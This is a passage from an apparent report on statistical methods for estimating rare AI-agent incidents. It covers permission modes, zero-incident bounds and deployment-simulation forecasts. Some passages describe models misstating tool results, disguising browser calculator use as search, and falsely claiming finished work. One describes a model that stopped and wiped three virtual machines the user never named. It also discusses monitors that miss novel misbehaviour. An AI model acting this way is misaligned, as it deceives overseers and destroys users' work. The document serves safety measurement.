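Anthropic also compared the modes in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

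Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested. But these percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions, which also depends on how often the pipeline flags a session:

harm found per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

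Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose the pipeline flags 1 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in every 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Then:

manual: 0.001 × 0.063 = 6.3 per 100,000 sessions

auto: 0.003 × 0.024 = 7.2 per 100,000 sessions

Auto mode now has the higher overall rate. This reversal happens whenever the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If it flags both equally often, auto mode keeps its full advantage. Neither calculation counts harm in sessions the pipeline did not flag.

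The pipeline might flag auto-mode sessions more often only because they contain more work. In that case, comparing rates per session would make auto mode look worse than it is. If auto-mode sessions in the example contained twice as many tool calls as manual ones, auto mode's rate for the same amount of work would be 3.6, below the manual rate of 6.3.

Users also chose their mode, perhaps according to the risk of the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and one Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode for such work. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review commands as well as the classifier does.

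Access to auto mode also changed during the sample period. Anthropic added it to the Pro plan in the week of May 18 and offered it through three outside cloud services in the first week of June. Some manual sessions therefore came from people who could not have chosen auto mode.

The published comparison does not include bypass mode, although Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip approval. Switching from bypass to auto mode adds a check on the agent. Anthropic acknowledged in its engineering post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully.

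### Carrying a rate from staff to customers

Auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in August 2026 that he and his team had used only auto mode for many months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. At OpenAI, most use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, is in Auto-review mode.

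Staff settings can differ in other ways. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes internal rules that allow connections to approved sites, block a public text-sharing site and limit web searches to cached pages. An agent under these rules has fewer chances to send data to the wrong place than one on a customer's unrestricted machine.

Suppose staff and customers differ only in permission mode, and agents attempt 100 unsafe actions per million tool calls in both groups. If all staff use auto mode and it catches 83% of the attempts, 17 get through. Suppose customers make a quarter of their calls in bypass mode and the rest in manual mode, where people catch 13.6% of unsafe actions. Then all 25 attempts in bypass mode and about 65 of the 75 in manual mode get through, for a total of about 90. That is more than five times the staff figure, and the true number could be higher because broad allow-rules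 prevent many prompts from appearing. A developer could apply the staff's rate of attempts to these customers, but not the staff's rate of completed unsafe actions or of harm. In practice, even the rate of attempts could differ, because auto mode encourages the agent to ask fewer questions.

The gap probably narrowed as auto mode spread. Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan in late March 2026, and administrators had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless a user or administrator had set another default. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

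*Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan by November 23. Anthropic's documentation limits that default to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with a recent version of Claude Code. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

If customers now make 80% of their calls in auto mode, 10% in manual mode and 10% in bypass mode, about 32 of the 100 unsafe actions would get through, still nearly twice the staff figure. Despite the new default, people who had chosen another mode can keep it, and organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode unless they choose otherwise.

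The new default also changes which users are in each group. In May and June, customers who used auto mode had mostly chosen it. Now many use it because they never changed the setting. Those who stay in manual mode may be unusually cautious or do unusually sensitive work. The harm rate in manual mode could therefore rise or fall without any change in how well people review commands.

A developer can partly correct for differences in permission settings by reweighting by mode, as with groups of users, but would need to update each mode's share of use whenever the default changes. Reweighting can't supply a rate for work that people do in only one mode. For example, a preview with manual approval would probably include no seven-hour overnight runs, so it would provide no evidence about the hazards agents meet in them.

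## What can a sample with few or no incidents show?

A preview may end with no known incidents, where an incident is whatever event the developer set out to count, such as an unsafe action. This result makes a high rate unlikely, though the rate may still be above zero. A short formula gives an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose every session has the same probability p of containing an incident, and sessions are independent of each other. The probability that N sessions all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^N. To find an upper bound on p, we look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

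(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ N

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) described this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were claiming series with no deaths. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

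Suppose 1,000 preview users each run 20 sessions with an agent and nobody finds an incident. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 sessions. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one such preview in 20 would find no incidents. At the upper bound, 10 million sessions after launch would produce 1,500 incidents. The true number could be far lower, but the preview can't rule out 1,500.

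We can also turn the formula around to find how many sessions a developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident:

| True rate | Sessions needed | Chance that 20,000 sessions include an incident | Expected incidents in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 86% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 18% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 2% | 10 |
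| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 0.2% | 1 |

The monitor raised no alerts at OpenAI's highest severity level in at least 20 million trajectories. If it missed nothing, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents would be 1.5 per 10 million trajectories.

One incident is too few to estimate the rate. If the preview of 20,000 sessions had included exactly one, the 95% interval would run from about 13 to 2,800 incidents per 10 million sessions.

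Comparing the incident rates of two versions of an agent takes much more data than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 test prompts with no harmful responses are enough to put a model's rate of harmful responses below 1% with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. By the same arithmetic, a developer checking whether a new version of an agent had halved an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions would need roughly 370,000 sessions with each version.

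### Missed incidents

So far, the bound assumes that the developer finds every incident. If its detector has a recall of r, a session produces a detected incident with probability p × r, so the bound becomes:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (N × r)

The upper bound on the incident rate from 20,000 clean sessions rises from 1.5 to 1.8 per 10,000 if the detector has the 83% recall that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier. At 19% recall, the bound would be 7.9 per 10,000, or up to 7,900 incidents in 10 million sessions. Clean sessions, however many there are, give no bound for incidents that the detector can't detect at all, such as damage that appears only outside the agent's logs.

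Road-injury counts also miss some incidents. In the United States, drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on testing driverless cars from the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported. Dividing 77 by the 75% that are reported gives about 103 injuries per 100 million miles.

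### Sessions from the same people

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the preview's 20,000 sessions came from only 1,000 people. If someone keeps a live database password in a project folder, their agent may come across it in every session. If someone else never gives the agent access to anything important, their twentieth session without an incident adds little evidence to the first 19.

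Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per user and ρ (rho) is the correlation between sessions from the same user. For rare events, ρ is approximately the chance that another of a user's sessions contains an incident if one does. The effective sample size is the number of sessions divided by the design effect.

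With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 20,000 sessions are then about as informative as 6,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to 4.3 per 10,000.

This is only a rough correction. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact confidence interval, because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, not the probability of seeing zero events. She recommends modeling the clusters directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which the incident rate varies from user to user. For the same 20,000 sessions and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 2.8 per 10,000, which is lower than the rough correction but still nearly twice the simple bound.

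A developer therefore learns more from adding users than from adding sessions with the same users. In this example, another 20 clean sessions from each of the 1,000 users would lower the beta-binomial bound from 2.8 to 1.9 per 10,000. The same number of clean sessions from 1,000 new users would lower it to 1.4.

A cluster can also be much larger than one person's sessions. Suppose 20 companies run 1,000 sessions each. Even if the correlation within a company is 0.01, the same model gives a bound of 6.3 per 10,000, more than four times the simple bound.

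Some hazards depend almost entirely on a company's systems, such as whether an agent can reach the live database from a test folder. If all 20,000 sessions took place in one company's codebase, the developer has examined only one set of systems. With N = 1, the formula (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 0.95, so up to 95% of other companies could have the hazard. With 20 companies and no sign of it, the bound would be 14%. (The rule of three gives 15%, because the approximation is slightly too high for small samples.)

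Repeated attempts at the same attack may also not be independent. In Anthropic's test of Claude in Chrome, the current version with Claude Opus 5 withstood ten attempts at each of 129 attack scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. If repeated attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to only 129 independent trials and the bound would be 2.3%. The right bound probably lies between these, and both apply only to attacks like those tested.

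*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that several AI developers had published. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while the Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be treated as a number of independent trials. The paper also points out that a published 0% may include some successes, since six in 1,290 attempts would appear as 0% if the developer rounded to whole percentages. In the browser test, Anthropic gave other results to one decimal place. Even one success would then have appeared as 0.1%, so the reported zero is probably exact.

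Developers sometimes count events in a different unit from the one they tested. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

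### The 52 overeager actions

It is easy to underestimate the uncertainty in a sample with few events. The usual textbook confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With zero events, the standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that medical studies without adverse events often omit the interval.

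The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by applying the reasoning behind the rule of three at both ends. Its upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of incidents or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The nearest whole number of misses is 9 (17.3%), which gives an interval of about 8% to 30%, so the classifier's recall on similar actions could be anywhere from about 70% to 92%. If a detector with this recall found nothing in 20,000 independent sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate would be between 1.6 and 2.1 per 10,000 sessions. Here, the uncertainty about recall matters less than the small number of sessions.

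The count of 9 is approximate. Anthropic also reported that the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, which doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the classifier, in which case the 17% may not correspond to a whole number either. With three or four misses, the filter's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

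The full classifier's second stage reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can only add misses, and it added about five. The overlap between the intervals for the filter and the full classifier therefore doesn't mean that the difference between them could be chance. When two detectors judge the same cases, a developer should look at the cases on which they disagree. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, plans its comparisons this way, replaying the same faults under different designs and comparing the runs in which one design causes damage and another doesn't.

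The interval from 8% to 30% accounts only for chance variation in which 52 actions were drawn from a larger pool of similar ones. The 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests is far outside the interval because those requests came from a different pool. The interval should be wider if several of the 52 actions came from the same employee or project.

### A best estimate after zero incidents

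An upper bound is useful when a developer wants to know how bad things could be. To plan how many people it needs to investigate incidents, it needs a best estimate, and zero is a poor one if incidents are possible. A common alternative is the Jeffreys estimate:

estimated rate = (k + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

Here k is the number of incidents. The estimate is Bayesian, which means we start with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible rate is, and update it with the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half an incident and half a clean session to the record.

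For 20,000 sessions without an incident, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 20,001, or 0.25 per 10,000. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 250 incidents, one sixth of the number at the upper bound.

Another common prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which amounts to adding one whole incident and one whole clean session to the data. It gives an estimate of 0.5 per 10,000, or 500 incidents after launch. With no incidents in the preview, this is twice the previous estimate, but with nine, the two would differ by only about 5%. Neither prior is very realistic, because both put half their probability on incident rates above 50%.

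Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using what is already known instead. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established X-ray dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centered on the old dye's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate is 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

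We should be cautious about that estimate. It is one seventh of the old dye's risk, even though the old dye would have had about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. The estimate fell so far because their prior had only as much weight as data from 28 patients. A prior with the same average but the weight of 5,000 patients would have given an estimate of 0.145%, almost the same as the old dye's risk.

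A developer could base its prior on an earlier version of its agent. Suppose that version had 2 incidents in 10,000 sessions, and the developer gives this record full weight. Adding the new agent's 20,000 incident-free sessions gives 2 incidents in 30,000 sessions, or 0.67 per 10,000. If the new agent works very differently, the developer should give the old record less weight and publish the estimate under several weights.

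Using the upper bound as a cautious best estimate can lead people to underestimate a risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn screening program for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. About 13,000 healthy babies had correctly tested negative before the daughter of one of the authors became the first to test positive. The higher the test's false-positive rate, the less likely it was that she had the disorder. Her chance of having it was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three bound, but 5.3% with the authors' best estimate of that rate.

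The same thing can happen with agents. A developer may estimate the chance of an unsafe action in a hazardous situation by dividing the rate of unsafe actions by the hazard rate. If the developer uses an upper bound for the hazard rate, the agent will look better at handling hazards than it is.

### Kinds of incident not yet seen

A developer may have seen several kinds of incident and want to know how much it has yet to discover. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once:

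chance that the next session shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ N

Suppose a preview of 20,000 sessions includes 30 incidents of eight kinds, with no more than one incident in any session:

| Kind of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Deleted too much after a vague request | 12 |
| Used a password without permission | 9 |
| Overwrote a colleague's changes | 3 |
| Stopped somebody else's job | 2 |
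| Four other kinds | 1 each |

The chance that the next session will have a new kind of incident is about 4 ÷ 20,000, or 2 per 10,000. In 10 million sessions after launch, we would expect about 2,000 incidents of kinds that did not occur in the preview, which is 4 in 30 of all incidents, or 13%.

To see why this works, imagine removing one session at random from the record. Four of the 20,000 sessions contained a kind of incident that appears in no other session, so the chance of removing one of them is 4 in 20,000. The removed session stands in for the next one, which the developer hasn't seen.

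The estimate is rough when few kinds of incident appear exactly once. A count of four could easily have been two or seven by chance, and the estimate would then have been 1,000 or 3,500 incidents. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts incidents. If reviewers put the four single cases into one "other" category, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. It is also zero when the preview has no incidents, so the developer still needs the rule of three then. Li and colleagues' rule for when to stop testing concerns the same quantity.

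Developers can learn more from a sample with no incidents by looking for near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce a bad response, even if the model's first response is safe. One way is to have the model respond to the same request many times.

The researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the set of requests gets larger. With 1,000 requests, they can measure the probability that the riskiest 1% of requests reach, and the higher probability that the riskiest 0.1% reach. They extend this trend to estimate the probability for the riskiest 0.001%, or about one request in 100,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

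A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a count of zero bad responses would give only an upper bound. The method fits its trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual requests can change the result. It also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which is doubtful when early users are mostly engineers.

The developer of a coding agent could return to each hazardous situation in the agent's logs and have it choose its next action 1,000 times. If the agent deleted shared branches in three of the runs from one situation, the developer would know about a risk that didn't appear in the original session. These repeated runs improve the estimate of how often the agent acts unsafely in the situations it has met, but not the estimate of the hazard rate.

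### Test miles for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a close parallel, because their developers also wanted to use a limited trial to show that a rare harm was rare enough. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. They were involved in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which was fatal. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, zero deaths in 1.3 million miles is consistent with a rate of up to 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

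Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the cars would need to drive about 64 million miles without a death.

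Measuring the rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 events, however rare they are. At the death rate for human driving, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A coding agent with one incident per 10,000 sessions would need about 960,000 sessions. A popular product could reach that number within days of launch, but a preview with 1,000 users running 20 sessions each would produce only 20,000.

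Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. They also find that injuries are much easier to study than deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. Hazardous situations are likewise more common than harm, so a developer can learn more from a preview by counting both.

In the invented example at the start of this report, the agent met 20 hazardous situations per 1,000 sessions. A preview of 20,000 sessions would include about 400, enough to measure the hazard rate to within about 10% if the situations were independent. If the agent handled all 400 safely, the upper bound on its chance of acting unsafely in such a situation would be 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. Multiplying by the hazard rate gives:

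0.02 × 0.0075 = 1.5 unsafe actions per 10,000 sessions

The developer would get the same bound from the 20,000 clean sessions without looking for hazardous situations. But finding these situations lets the developer recreate them and test the agent many more times. If the agent then handled 10,000 independent recreated situations safely, the bound on its chance of acting unsafely in such a situation would fall to 0.03%, and the bound per session to 0.06 per 10,000. The bound for 10 million sessions would then be about 60 unsafe actions instead of 1,500.

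The lower bound holds only if the agent is as likely to act unsafely in the recreated situations as in real ones. The recreated situations also need to differ from one another. If the developer made 25 slight variations of each of the original 400, the agent would probably respond similarly to each set of variations, and the 10,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent tests.

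## Can logs from an earlier model predict the rate for a new one?

A developer whose previous model is already in use can test the next one on logs of real requests. In deployment simulation, the new model continues logged conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well this method forecasts the new model's rate of misbehavior after release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

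1. Sample recent conversations with the old model. In each, pick a user message at random, keep everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and calculate the share of responses that it flags. This is the forecast.
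5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The simulation deletes the old model's answer and has the new model write one. If the new model makes up a search result, the grader counts that as lying about tools.

Because the requests are an ordinary sample, the forecast is a rate per 100,000 responses in normal use. Realistic requests also matter because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled as evaluations 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

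The roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in the study involved four models, took place between August 2025 and March 2026, and had no file attachments. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven concerned unacceptable content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

### How accurate were the chat forecasts?

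The results for GPT-5.4 include both close forecasts and bad misses. These are five of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
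| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, the researchers' term for misusing the browser as a calculator, would nearly disappear. Instead, it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

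OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between the forecasts and the later rates across three releases and 20 behaviors. The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate were 10, a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 would have an error of that size.

The high correlation is weak evidence that the simulation predicts well, because GPT-5.4's most common tracked behavior was about 150 times as frequent as its rarest, and any forecast that puts the behaviors in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

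Williams and colleagues tested that assumption as a rival forecast and found no overall gain from the simulation. They scored each forecast by how surprising the later counts would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). It comes out ahead on average if we leave out false factual claims, where the old rate was much closer than the simulation, but falls further behind if we leave out lying about tools instead.

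The simulation was more useful for behaviors whose rates changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5× between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the other 9. Before release, though, a developer doesn't know which rates will change. The calculator forecast shows that the developer also can't trust the simulation just because it predicts a large change.

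For launch decisions, it may be enough to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%).

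Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts failed to predict concerned extremist content. No model had given a bad response to any of the prompts on that topic, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead on very few cases. Still, the three cases illustrate a weakness of fixed tests, which become useless for comparing models once every model passes.

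The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly made in advance. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected errors in the rates they were comparing against. The simulation did not significantly beat the old rates at any of these stages.

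### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people send the new model different requests. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Suppose this produced the following invented rates:

| How the new model's rate was obtained | Cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
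| Real use | 20 |
| Simulation on its own conversations | 10 |
| Simulation on the old model's conversations | 15 |

The simulation on the new model's own conversations has the right requests, so the drop from the actual rate of 20 to 10 must come from the environment, an environment error of 2×. Switching to the old model's conversations changes only the requests and raises the simulated rate from 10 to 15, a traffic-shift error of 1.5×. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is wrong by only 1.33×. A forecast can therefore be close to the actual rate even when both errors are larger, and they might not cancel next time.

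For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

A developer can measure environment error before release by simulating the old model on that model's past conversations and comparing the results with its known rates, but can't measure traffic shift until people use the new model. Sampling recent conversations can reduce the shift, because for a typical behavior the rate varied more within one model's time in use than between successive models. Some of that variation may have come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions rather than changes in users' requests.

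The smaller effect of traffic shift is encouraging, but the models compared were successive versions of ChatGPT with largely the same kinds of users. A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

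Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average WildChat error for dishonest and similar behaviors rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, although the difference could be due to chance.

Old conversations from different people therefore gave a rough idea of later rates. A preview with engineers may not predict an agent's rate among consumers as well, because an agent's hazards also depend on the systems it can reach, whereas most of what determines a chat response is in the conversation itself.

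The sample size limits chat forecasts too. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

The researchers set a higher threshold for ruling out new kinds of misbehavior. They found none when they checked about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after release, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than 2.9 of every 100,000 responses, or about 20 times in the sample. This conclusion assumes that the automated search detects any behavior that appears at least ten times. The search did find calculator hacking in a test on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behavior first appeared, but that is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

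### Replaying coding agents

For a coding agent, continuing an old conversation is much harder. A single run can include hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on the state of the files, servers and network at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools instead. When the agent issued a command, this tool simulator returned what the real system might have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had begun. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

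- the original trajectory, so that an identical command could get an identical result and a failed connection could fail again;
- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in a container where the simulator could actually run commands that didn't need outside systems;
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same trajectory and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was run with all four kinds of help, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

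This is a large improvement, but the average could hide failures in hazardous situations. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 contains a hazardous situation, and the judge always spots the fake in those trajectories but can only guess in the rest. The simulator's win rate would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. A developer would have to test realism separately on trajectories with deletions, passwords and blocked actions.

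The original trajectory also becomes less useful when the new model acts differently. If GPT-5.4 stopped after a login error and GPT-5.5 tries six other ways to get in, the log contains no results for those attempts. The simulator must predict whether each would have worked, and those predictions could determine whether the agent appears safe.

The sample included only trajectories for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. It may therefore underrepresent work that depends on outside systems, such as repairing a live service, where a mistake can often do the most damage.

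As a check on the method, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own trajectories and compared the results with actual internal use. OpenAI says the rates of misbehavior matched "just about, within error bars". This suggests that the tool simulator did not greatly distort the agent's behavior. The check doesn't test whether the simulation can predict a new model's rate, because GPT-5.4 also produced the original trajectories. It also provides no evidence about outside users, since every trajectory came from staff.

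The comparison also used the same monitoring model for the simulated and real trajectories. If the monitor misses half the cases in both, the forecast will match the later measurement even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence of how often the monitor misses cases. On 21 real internal transcripts that staff had rated as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated checks. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time.

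The monitor did worse when OpenAI simulated an unanticipated kind of misbehavior by removing that kind from the monitor's instructions. It still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss many cases of a new kind.

### Have later releases confirmed the forecasts?

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI forecast that the model would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, nearly always in minor ways. The simulated rate of severity-3 behavior was 0.01% for both models, which would be about 12 cases each in a sample of 120,000 trajectories. Because the rates are rounded, each count could be anywhere from 6 to 18, so one model's rate could have been nearly three times the other's.

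OpenAI has not properly scored its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's later rates, and that it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future. The harassment forecasts suggest how large the change was. In April, OpenAI forecast 56 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no significant difference between the two models when it simulated both with the new method. Most of the drop therefore probably came from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

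OpenAI could still estimate environment error by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own ChatGPT conversations. The median error was 1.2× for unacceptable content and 1.5× for dishonest and similar behaviors. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's simulated rate instead of its real rate. If the environment halves both rates, the comparison is unaffected, but an error that affects only one model, perhaps because it uses a certain tool more often, won't cancel out.

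The best evidence so far that the method can predict a coding agent's behavior comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that the new model would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal use, and OpenAI saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real work. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. For example, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code, possibly including unsaved work.

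Some of the trajectories came from employees' use of a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not purely a prediction from an older model's logs. The simulator was also less convincing than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, now the judge, picked its endings as the real ones in 42% of comparisons, though it may be better than the previous judge at detecting simulated endings.

OpenAI suspects that part of the increase also comes from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its employees use widely. Customers who choose lower settings may see a smaller increase. OpenAI recommends using the results as evidence about internal risk rather than as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

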